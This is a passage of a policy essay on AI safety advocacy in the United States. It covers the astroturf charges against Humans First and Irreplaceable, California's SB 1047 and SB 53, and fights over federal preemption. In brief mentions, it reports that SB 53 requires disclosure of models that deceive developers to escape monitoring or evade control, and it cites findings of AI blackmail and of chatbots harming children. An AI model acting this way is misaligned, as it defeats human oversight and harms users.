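Allen replied that he had been working on the subject for years and had not been "head-hunted and stooged". Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, had been a leading organiser in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group of young activists. He told NBC News plainly that the Center had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which the group would repay from individual donations. This was the best of the replies because it confirmed the part of the story that records could prove, though only after an opponent had published it.

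The Center went further than anyone at Anthropic had, writing on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, "the better". Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The Center may have come to disagree with its donor after taking the money. But it did not mention the grants in the remark as NBC News reported it, so a reader who knew of them would find the remark evasive.

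Geoffrey Miller's reply was unusual because he is a member of Humans First, an effective altruist and a political conservative. He was angry that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign, and he urged other effective altruists to fight back harder when senior officials smear their movement. Miller is a counterexample to Schachtel's claim that the movement can reach conservatives only by disguising itself, but he also confirms that the two groups overlap. He did not address the founding or the loan. He said he did not have time that week to write a detailed rebuttal and offered to promote anyone else's.

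One effective altruist who answered him thought that rebuttals from inside the movement would do little, and that the most useful defenders are fair-minded outsiders who know it well enough to recognise an unfair attack. Humans First was in trouble because someone had gone looking for a conservative to appoint, but nobody can create that kind of defender by appointment.

### Which links the record supports

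The men Schachtel names did incorporate Humans First, and the incorporation records list Center staff as its first employees, according to a Fox News Digital review cited in Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026). Schachtel is also right that the Center's people sought out a conservative leader, as Steinhauser himself says.

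The documented funding link is weaker than Schachtel suggests. Records show grants from Open Philanthropy to the Center, and both sides agree that the Center lent money to Humans First. Nobody has shown that the loan came out of those grants, although money in a general budget is hard to trace. Kremer told Transformer in the summer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not give the amount. Humans First did not answer when asked whether it had other funders.

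In May Kremer denied any connection with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. "We have not taken any money from him. I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She added that he had not given to the Center for several years and that Humans First had already separated from it when she joined. The group had been its own corporation since January, but people at the Center were still helping to choose its leaders and had asked about the job she took. Her denial may be literally true, but it would have been stronger if she had mentioned the loan, which anyone checking her claim about Moskovitz can find within minutes.

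Schachtel's account of Allen is weaker. He says that Allen became a co-founder "in collaboration with" the Future of Life Institute, and cites a private meeting in Manhattan and a conference in New Orleans in January 2026. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, had invited Allen to both. The invitations show that safety groups courted Allen, but not that anyone gave him his opinions, which he had been broadcasting to Bannon's audience well before the conference.

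The censorship charge is an inference with little evidence behind it. Schachtel's essay quotes no proposal from Humans First to control what AI systems say. In a May letter that more than 60 Trump loyalists signed, the group asked that the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That resembles the licensing that Senator Blumenthal proposed in 2023, so Schachtel has a point that the policy came from AI safety circles. A conservative could reasonably fear that a later administration would use the approval power to punish companies for their chatbots' politics. But this is an objection to the policy, and it would apply equally whatever the group's origins.

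In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, Schachtel wrote after the July protests that the San Francisco founders "still maintain operational control" of Humans First. The article offers no evidence for this, and events since March mostly suggest otherwise. A month after the church meeting, Humans First dropped its left wing and became a conservative organisation with Kremer in the chair. McCoy left, and so did Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement. Kremer's new hires and advisers came largely from Trump's campaigns and administration. One had been a senior adviser in Trump's first White House, and another had signed the false electoral certificate for Trump in Georgia in 2020. If the change were only for show, the founders would hardly have needed to lose their original co-founder. But a lender can still influence a borrower who cannot repay, and outsiders can't rule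 that out without knowing the loan's terms.

In the same article, Schachtel grants that much conservative scepticism about AI is "entirely genuine" and says that his reporting concerned only who built the organisation. Most people who repeat his charge leave this out. He was answering Virginia Heffernan of The New Republic, who had argued, by his account, that effective altruists fostered the group and then handed it over to conservatives, which she considered honest coalition-building. Schachtel replied that nobody can hand over a grassroots movement, because a movement that can be handed over must first have been built by somebody. Humans First did fit the definition of astroturf in March, since professionals had created and financed a group that promised to put AI "in the hands of everyday people". Whether it still fits depends on who has joined since.

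### Humans First after the change

The July protests are the best evidence on that point. Humans First had turned to opposing data centres, and on 18 July it called a national day of protest. Fox News Digital found thin crowds at five of the events and found a chapter of the Illinois Green Party on the group's own list of organisers. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien had already accused the group of using a left-wing network to set up its protests.

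Transformer's reporter attended a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain to the site of a planned data centre. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise it, didn't know who Kremer was until a journalist told her that day. Progressives had written to her beforehand, worried that Humans First was too right-wing, and she told them the protest was about the data centre. The protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and hardly any knew more about Humans First than its name.

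These people were plainly not actors, and a Republican consultant's claim that photographs showed AI-generated protesters was apparently wrong. But they were not members of Humans First either, and their grievance against the company CoreWeave did not come from the group. It is fair to say both that Humans First borrowed other people's anger, as a critic might put it, and that it gave scattered protests a common date.

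Dropping the left wing did not end the attacks. Transformer concluded that it may have intensified them, partly because free-market conservatives dislike Kremer's kind of populism. The critics focused less on effective altruism and more on Green Party organisers and a progressive fundraising platform, and Leading the Future's side compared Kremer to a leader of the mob that stormed the Bastille. This change might suggest that the label had lost some force, but the critics were still making the same accusation of a disguise.

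Kremer has kept allies on the right, which is a better sign. More than 60 Trump supporters signed her letter two months after the president's own adviser called her group a front. She was lobbying members of Congress in late July, and Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* relays a Washington Post report that treated her as a prominent voice in a real revolt among Trump's supporters. On the left, Spitfire News objected to the alliance, warning that progressives who join conservatives to "protect kids" from technology companies may be helping politicians who want to keep information about LGBTQ people from children.

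### Irreplaceable

When Humans First became conservative, its left wing was supposed to become a separate organisation, and in August Transformer reported that the split was still in progress. Irreplaceable launched on 28 August with veterans of the Sunrise Movement and the climate group 350.org. Ornstein, formerly of Humans First, was one of its strategists. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, The Atlantic reported that he also worked at the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable is most likely the left wing of Humans First under another name, but that is an inference from the people involved and the timing.

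The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced 14 "AI Safety Communicators," including Ornstein, to the effective altruist community and described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center. But on its home page, Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans" and does not mention the Center. Coefficient Giving had made the same mistake when it reassured effective altruists on their forum about a tie that its public announcement left out.

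Irreplaceable does not name its donors. Its privacy page refers to an Education Fund and an Action Fund, and its website takes donations through ActBlue, the Democrats' usual platform. One contributor, Garrison Lovely, has identified himself. Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, told his readers that he sits on the non-profit's board and is giving it his share of the royalties from his book on the AI industry. The disclosure was proper but slightly awkward, since his newsletter had exposed the undisclosed sponsors of pro-industry influencers.

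The group's most quoted expense is its pay for organisers, $2,000 a week. According to Protos, each organiser would look after about a dozen campuses, contact large numbers of people, build political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. The group planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Covering 100 campuses would take nine organisers, who would cost $18,000 a week, or about $126,000 over the seven weeks between the launch and the walkout. One well-off donor or a few thousand small donors could pay that. Irreplaceable does not say which it was, and it cannot be worked out from the figure.

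Paying organisers is also ordinary. Trade unions and election campaigns do it, and they aren't usually called astroturf for it. The payments would look bad if students had been led to believe their recruiters were volunteers, or if the money came from someone the students would object to. Publishing the donors' names would settle the second point.

Irreplaceable is open about its aims. It demands "a say, a stake, a slowdown", and explains the slowdown as a way to prevent AI that poses "existential risks to humans and the planet". Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* describes how the group intends to gather anger over electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety, bring unions and faith groups into a coalition in 2027, and win binding federal rules by the start of 2030. Because the plan is public, nobody who reads it would be joining under false pretences, though an opponent might say that the group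 means to use people's anger about electricity bills to pass a law about extinction. The extinction argument is even more prominent on the walkout page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which relies heavily on quoted warnings from people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the walkouts amounted to

On 20 October students walked out in many places, though how many took part is uncertain. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that day that organisers expected more than 50 locations. That is half the number of colleges in the plan, but one location could draw students from several colleges. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from seven universities at one rally outside the Massachusetts State House. The Italian broadcaster TGCOM24's *Prima "compagno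 di studi", oggi nemico* later described thousands of students and protests in 31 states. If "thousands" is right, the average site drew about a hundred people or fewer, unless the total was well over five thousand.

Local reports are consistent with modest crowds. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) gives no count for Boston, where "some students" left class at Northeastern and the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association spoke against replacing teachers with screens. In San Diego, a few dozen students marched the same day to demand that California State University end its contract with OpenAI, which it had renewed for three years at $39 million despite a budget crisis. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) does not mention Irreplaceable, so the march may only have coincided with the walkout.

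The students mostly had their own reasons. At Florida A&M, a historically black university, the organisers belonged to Dream Defenders, and they talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter sees their applications. A Northeastern student told Boston 25 News that AI needed more regulation, a much milder demand than a freeze. It seems unlikely that a hired campaign scripted these arguments.

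None of these reports mentions effective altruism, so on that count Irreplaceable did better than Anthropic or Humans First. The comparison is a little unfair, because a local television station covering a march does not usually look into who paid the organisers. Protos did look, and it named effective altruism in its headline within weeks of the launch.

The following month, students at an arts school in New Haven held a walkout that no national group had called. The school had made an AI-generated poster to celebrate a student, Gabriel, who was upset because he didn't want his image in an AI system. He and a fellow student, Ash Emka, planned a petition and then the walkout. Nearly 200 students joined, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026), which was several times the San Diego crowd.

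### Allies and hired spokespeople

Both campaigns depend on the difference between an ally and a paid spokesperson, which the word "astroturf" blurs. Unlike a spokesperson, who delivers a message for whoever pays, an ally has its own members and reasons and would hold its position even if the safety movement vanished. An outsider can usually tell the two apart without knowing anyone's private motives.

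One way to judge funded advocates is to check whether they have a record of holding the same views before the funding. Allen has such a record, and Kremer has less of one. She met Allen in December 2025, before anyone at the Center knew of her, and she says that stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her to the issue. But her case against AI first made the news when she took the job, and Steinhauser recommended her for her skill at gathering crowds and handling the media.

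Membership matters as well, because members can quit or vote their leaders out. Irreplaceable lists 18 partner organisations for the walkout, and some of them, such as National Nurses United and Public Citizen, existed long before chatbots became a public concern. The Sunrise Movement had its own dispute with the industry before Irreplaceable launched. Common Dreams (2026) reported that more than 30 student activists protested at OpenAI's Washington office on 10 August and that police arrested several. Sunrise would not need to be paid to do this again. Irreplaceable itself is weaker on this point, because it had no members when it began hiring.

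Disagreement helps distinguish an ally from a hired spokesperson because it is hard to fake. A spokesperson stays close to the client's position, while an ally makes demands the client might not want. Kremer's campaign against data centres is one example. Another is the argument about the centres' water use, which many local opponents lead with but some safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated, as Understanding AI notes. The Center may not mind the opposition to data centres, since slowing their construction would also slow AI. If the two sides fall out, an ally can leave and take its people along, as Allen did when Humans First became partisan, whereas a client can replace a spokesperson.

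By these signs, Allen and the groups that joined the October walkout look like allies. Kremer started closer to a hired spokesperson, in a job that the Center's people had created, and has since behaved more like the organisation's owner. Irreplaceable's core staff are experienced climate activists working for a group that the safety movement apparently founded and that has not disclosed its funding. They may believe everything they say, but people have to take that on trust until the group names its donors.

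Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders present no such difficulty. According to The National (2026), Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute petition against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in late 2025, before Humans First existed. He also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups. Tegmark helped coordinate the declaration, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report. Even Schachtel accepts that Bannon's doubts about AI are probably sincere and that the declaration's organisers "harvested" views they had not created.

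Sanders answers to voters in Vermont. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The reasons he gave included the economy, democracy, privacy and emotional well-being, as well as human survival.

On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, on a programme that also included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Maria Curi of Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, was due to join them. Neither Sanders nor Bannon works for the institute or depends on it for an audience, though an opponent could point out that a group with long ties to AI safety organised the event and invited the speakers. The Daily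 Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes a statement in which Bannon, in his usual style, accused "oligarchs" of lying about the dangers.

This independence makes the label useless against them, but also makes them unreliable partners. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, Javaid and Huo (2026) found the two men's policy proposals far apart. Safety groups can share a stage with both men but will struggle to draft a bill that both would support.

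## From SB 1047 to SB 53: rewriting a bill around transparency

Advocates can also answer the "effective altruist" label by asking lawmakers for something different. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried two AI safety bills through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Critics had attacked SB 1047 as the work of effective altruists. Some of the people who worked on the first bill also worked on SB 53, but it required much less of AI companies, and its supporters presented it as a transparency law.

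### What the two bills required

SB 1047 would have made developers answerable for what their most powerful models did. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required them to take "reasonable care" that a model did not cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The final version of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but mostly lets them decide how to do it.

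| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations in training, at a cost above $100 million, and some models adapted from these | More than 10^26 calculations in training; most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a barely supervised model; comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident in which a model gives expert-level weapons help, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control |
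| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No general duty |
| Safety plan | Written before training, published with redactions, open in full to the attorney general | Published with redactions; the developer must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
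| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation where a violation does harm or threatens it imminently, 30 percent for repeat violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
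| State oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Cloud providers | Must check who is buying enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on the computing power to train a model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the company would have needed safeguards that reduced the risk to a reasonable level before it released the model. If it had released the model without them and people had died, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million as well as damages. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own published framework, and it may release the model if the framework permits. If it breaks the framework, it can be fined up to $1 million per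 violation, which is 0.05 percent of its revenue.

SB 53 also lost provisions on its way through the legislature. The version the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for academics and start-ups that had also been part of SB 1047. Wiener added the transparency rules in July. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits from 2030 and a requirement that companies disclose whether they could shut down their models (*SB 53*, 2025). The final law contains neither. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators added the audits and then removed them.

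Other amendments weakened the bill's transparency requirements. The July version would have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Under the final law, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, became reportable only if it results in death or injury. But one amendment broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50.

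### The charge against SB 1047's sponsors

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode, then called Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted CalCompute.

The technology policy writer Dean Ball made the most thorough case against them in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which the online magazine Pirate Wires published in 2024, shortly before the Assembly voted. Ball asked why Wiener, an ambitious San Francisco politician, would anger the technology industry over a bill that, by Ball's account, almost everyone outside effective altruism opposed. He answered that the movement had long had influence over Wiener.

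Ball began with Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, which by his count had reached nearly $10 million when Wiener turned to the Center. The Center and its director, Hendrycks, then "drafted the bill in all but name". Ball also pointed to the campaign for more housing, which Wiener had championed since at least 2018. Open Philanthropy had given that cause about $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball also reported that Hendrycks had co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to companies covered by SB 1047. Above all, he thought people in the movement had talked among themselves for so long that they took speculative ideas for settled facts, such as the idea that an AI might pretend to be friendly while planning to kill people.

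The grants and the sponsorship are facts. Ball did not show who wrote which clauses. Sponsors of California bills often supply the first draft, so he may well have been right about the drafting, but it would also have been unremarkable.

The housing connection is much weaker because it shows that Open Philanthropy and Wiener had an ally in common, but not why he would adopt the funder's views on AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists that supported the bill, gives a simpler explanation. Its author writes that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to the senator, and cites a New York Times report that the idea for the bill came from "A.I. salons" he attended in San Francisco. This confirms that people near the movement persuaded Wiener, but by talking to him.

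Ball's claim that SB 1047 had hardly any support outside the movement held up poorly. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill. After opponents put out a poll with a loaded question, people from both sides agreed on a fairer one, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Astral Codex Ten, the source for all of this, also reports some facts that support Ball. Hendrycks advised Musk's AI company on safety and probably influenced the endorsement, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the bill's allies in show business, is a long-time effective altruist.

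### How the sponsors replied in 2024

Hendrycks gave the clearest reply. After Pirate Wires reported on the start-up, he announced he would divest his stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million. This answered the charge that he would profit from the bill, though critics could say he acted only after a journalist had noticed.

Nathan Calvin, then the Center's senior policy counsel, said openly that the Center had set up the Action Fund because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help and it wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". Ball quoted this as evidence for his case, and it does support him. But Calvin's account also made the relationship look ordinary, since legislators often ask outside experts for help.

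Encode answered by recruiting more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, allies who were plainly not effective altruists. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, argued that lawmakers did not have to choose between present harms and future catastrophes because the same companies were responsible for both. After the veto, Ball accused the sponsors of opportunism, saying that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and would support anything that "hurts AI".

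Wiener defended the bill on its merits. He described it as light-touch regulation and, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, as a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments the large AI companies had already made. He also accepted amendments in August 2024 that dropped a proposed new agency, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the weaker duty of reasonable care, and limited the penalties the state could seek before any harm had occurred. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the amended version reasonable. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, supported it.

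The companies' positions were the best available answer to the charge that the bill served big AI firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk's xAI supported it. Astral Codex Ten complained that opponents kept calling the bill a corporate plot.

### What changed by 2025

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor, so opponents lost their easiest target. The Secure AI Project took its place beside Encode and Economic Security California Action, the California counterpart of the 2024 sponsor. The California Senate Rules Committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), does not list the Center as a supporter either.

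The organizations changed more than the people did. Calvin, who had spoken for the Center in 2024, now worked for Encode. Encode AI (2025) quoted him in its July press release on the new amendments without mentioning his old job. Press releases seldom list former employers, so this was hardly concealment, but an opponent could have found the connection by comparing two articles. No source shows whether the Center withdrew to protect the bill or because it had other priorities.

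More importantly, the governor now had his own experts. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a group to study the regulation of frontier models, and its leaders were hard to call effective altruists. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes was a dean at Berkeley. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that its shutdown requirement would ruin open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Astral Codex Ten published an angry complaint that few people mentioned her own AI start-up, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a leader of the campaign against the bill.

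The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents and that the state protect whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify". It did not endorse any bill, but Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations within three weeks. The groups supporting the bill could then defend almost every clause by citing the governor's own report, and they did so point by point in a letter quoted in the Senate analysis. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), published by the governor's office, includes a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law "moves us towards" their principles. Li's support mattered more than any other endorsement, because nobody could plausibly call her a front for the people she had opposed a year earlier.

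Sponsors also put more emphasis on what companies already did. Encode's press release listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having made the voluntary commitments that the bill would put into law. The legislature made a similar argument in SB 53's findings, adding that some developers' reporting was not consistent enough. As the ASIS article shows, Wiener had used the same argument for SB 1047, but it fitted SB 53 far better because the large companies had published safety frameworks, while none had volunteered to pay punitive damages or answer to a state board.

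The Senate analysis listed 48 supporting organisations, including the three sponsors. Among them were the California Democratic Party, the University of California and several labour groups, such as the state federation of unions and the Iron Workers. Another was Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology and whose head of AI, Bruce Reed, had been a senior aide to President Biden. The list also named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, so legislators could easily see the movement's share of the coalition.

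Many of the outsiders had their own reasons for supporting the bill. Omidyar Network (2025), a technology philanthropy, endorsed 17 California bills in August, including SB 53. It listed SB 53 under "worker protection" and described only CalCompute and the whistleblower rules, although the transparency rules had been in the bill for more than a month.

### Why Newsom signed

Most legislators voted for the stronger bill, SB 1047. It received 48 votes in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and SB 53 received 59, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*. The Senate vote barely changed. Astral Codex Ten gives the final vote on SB 1047 as 29 to 9, though other records show 30 in favour, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the final vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8. The softer bill may have won over some Assembly members, but both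 houses had passed SB 1047 in 2024 despite the "effective altruist" label. The outcome changed because Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 was the weaker bill. It dropped the provisions on liability, shutdown and the power to forbid a release, which companies had feared most. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the law as narrower than earlier proposals with a "kill switch" and third-party audits. Wiener promoted the bill partly on what it left out. His office's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, issued while the bill was on Newsom's desk, said it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

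Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not easily explain why he signed SB 53. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations and limits most duties to companies with large revenues, so his objection should apply to it even more strongly. Astral Codex Ten argued that the objection was a pretext and that wealthy technology investors close to Newsom, such as Ron Conway, had talked him into the veto. That is a guess by the losing side, based partly on anonymous sources. If it is right, SB 53's weaker terms would also help explain why he signed it, because those investors would have had less reason to fight a bill without liability.

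Newsom's other objection in the veto message was that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He commissioned that analysis from experts, and SB 53 followed from it, so by signing SB 53 he completed a process he had started. This supports the view that Wiener's presentation of SB 53 mattered, but that presentation depended on the bill's contents. The experts recommended transparency, and a bill with SB 1047's duties could not have claimed to carry out their report.

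The change of sponsors has the least evidence behind it. Two of the three groups stayed, and nothing in Newsom's statements, as quoted in these documents, suggests that the Center for AI Safety's role had bothered him. Opponents may still have dropped the subject. The Senate analysis quotes a long letter against SB 53 from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, that does not mention effective altruism or anyone's funding. The association instead calls the bill's risks "hypothetical" and "speculative", describes models evading human control as a "highly abstract" risk, and objects to the burden on start-ups. It also criticises a $100 million cost threshold that the final law does not contain.

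The opponents had switched to a different argument, which looks like success by the first test, whether the answer weakened the label. But the comparison is uneven, because Ball was writing a magazine article in 2024, and trade associations writing to legislators tend to avoid that kind of attack. Outside the legislature, people were still asking who was behind the bill. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode covered SB 53, and Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. The word "hypothetical" also repeats one of the label's four charges, that the movement's fears are strange, without using the label itself.

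Industry's position changed somewhat. In 2024, three of the largest AI developers openly opposed SB 1047. In September 2025, the official list of SB 53's opponents contained eight business associations and no AI developers. The developers may have been able to accept the bill, or they may only have left their trade groups to object. The associations did not soften their position. The California Chamber of Commerce said in July that it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, and it was still opposed in September, after the audit requirement had been removed.

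Newsom also had a new reason to sign in 2025. The US Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws that July, and his office presented SB 53 as filling the gap left by Congress. All these changes came within a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which came later, don't help separate their effects because they were also disclosure laws.

### Old arguments in conventional language

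Some critics thought the reasons given for safety bills had changed while the purpose had not. The newsletter From the New World made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, before the veto. It said effective altruists had learned from the fight to stop talking about extinction and to use the language of counter-terrorism and national security, and were now presenting a bill meant to slow AI research as an Anthropic-supported bill about bioterrorism. It quoted a complaint by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started, that many people at other groups agreed with the institute privately but in public "say the watered-down version of the message".

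That complaint is good evidence that some advocates believed more than they said, but it does not show that the reasons they gave were false, because someone can fear both extinction and bioterrorism. Astral Codex Ten explained the change differently. Its author wrote that in 2010 nobody knew what AI would look like, so the movement worried about the one danger it could foresee. Once real systems existed, smaller dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism became apparent, and people who worried about near-term harms moved partway toward the movement's views.

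SB 53 gives the critics some further support, because in one respect the milder bill was closer than SB 1047 to the movement's original fear. In 2024 Ball cited deceptive AI as an example of the movement's parallel universe. The 2025 law requires companies to report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. It also counts "evading the control" of a developer or user among the catastrophic dangers, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not do explicitly.

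But this was done openly. Wiener called the rule on deception a "world-first requirement" in his press release. The Assembly committee's analysis, written for the legislators who would vote on the bill, quoted Hendrycks by name on "existential risks from AIs". The governor's experts had also listed loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, endorsing the bill in Encode's press release, cited recent findings of AI systems blackmailing and cheating. By 2025 anyone could examine the evidence for the movement's ideas, though a critic could still suspect that the experts had absorbed those ideas from the movement.

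A better reply to the charge is that disclosure makes sense whatever one thinks about extinction. A legislator who thinks the fear absurd can still want companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report accidents. Supporters wrote in their letter that the bill aimed both to address the risks and to "gather more evidence" about them, which should appeal to anyone who thinks the evidence is thin. Ball had suggested something like this after the veto, when he proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and predicted that honest work on any one of them would produce "something sensible". SB 53 became law with the last two.

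SB 53's findings make it harder to call disclosure a complete policy. They state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", the duty SB 1047 would have enforced, and that smaller developers may one day need further legislation. An opponent could reasonably conclude that the sponsors, most of whom had wanted SB 1047, hoped to seek further regulation later. Most people who accept a compromise hope for more later, and legislators who voted for disclosure remained free to vote against the next bill.

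Disclosure also works only if somebody uses the information. A company can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework and following it, so any pressure to improve has to come from customers, journalists or later legislators. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A low number of reports would not prove that the risks were hypothetical, because the law defines an incident narrowly. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it unless someone were hurt.

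## Child safety and the fight over federal preemption

Congress can override a state law such as SB 53, and the courts can strike it down. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried repeatedly to preempt, or override, state AI laws. AI safety groups opposed these efforts alongside parents and children's organisations, whom nobody could easily call effective altruists. Child safety was a powerful argument against preemption in 2025, but by 2026 supporters of preemption were also using child safety to argue their case.

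### The ban the Senate struck out

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a ten-year ban on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025, and Republicans put a version of it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that lawmakers later turned it into a condition on federal money, under which states that kept regulating AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Sam Altman told Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. David Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also backed the ban. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

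Republican state officials probably had the most influence on Republican senators. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter against the ban from a majority of Republican governors. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican at the centre of the fight, counted 37 attorneys general.

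Activists on the right appealed to both the president and voters. Mike Davis, a conservative campaigner, went on Steve Bannon's show to call the ban "AI amnesty" for big technology companies, and told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, warned that the ban would weaken states' power to protect "American children and working families", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

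Parents whose children had died from online harms also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Musicians mattered because Nashville's country music industry, in Blackburn's home state, had championed a law against AI copies of an artist's voice.

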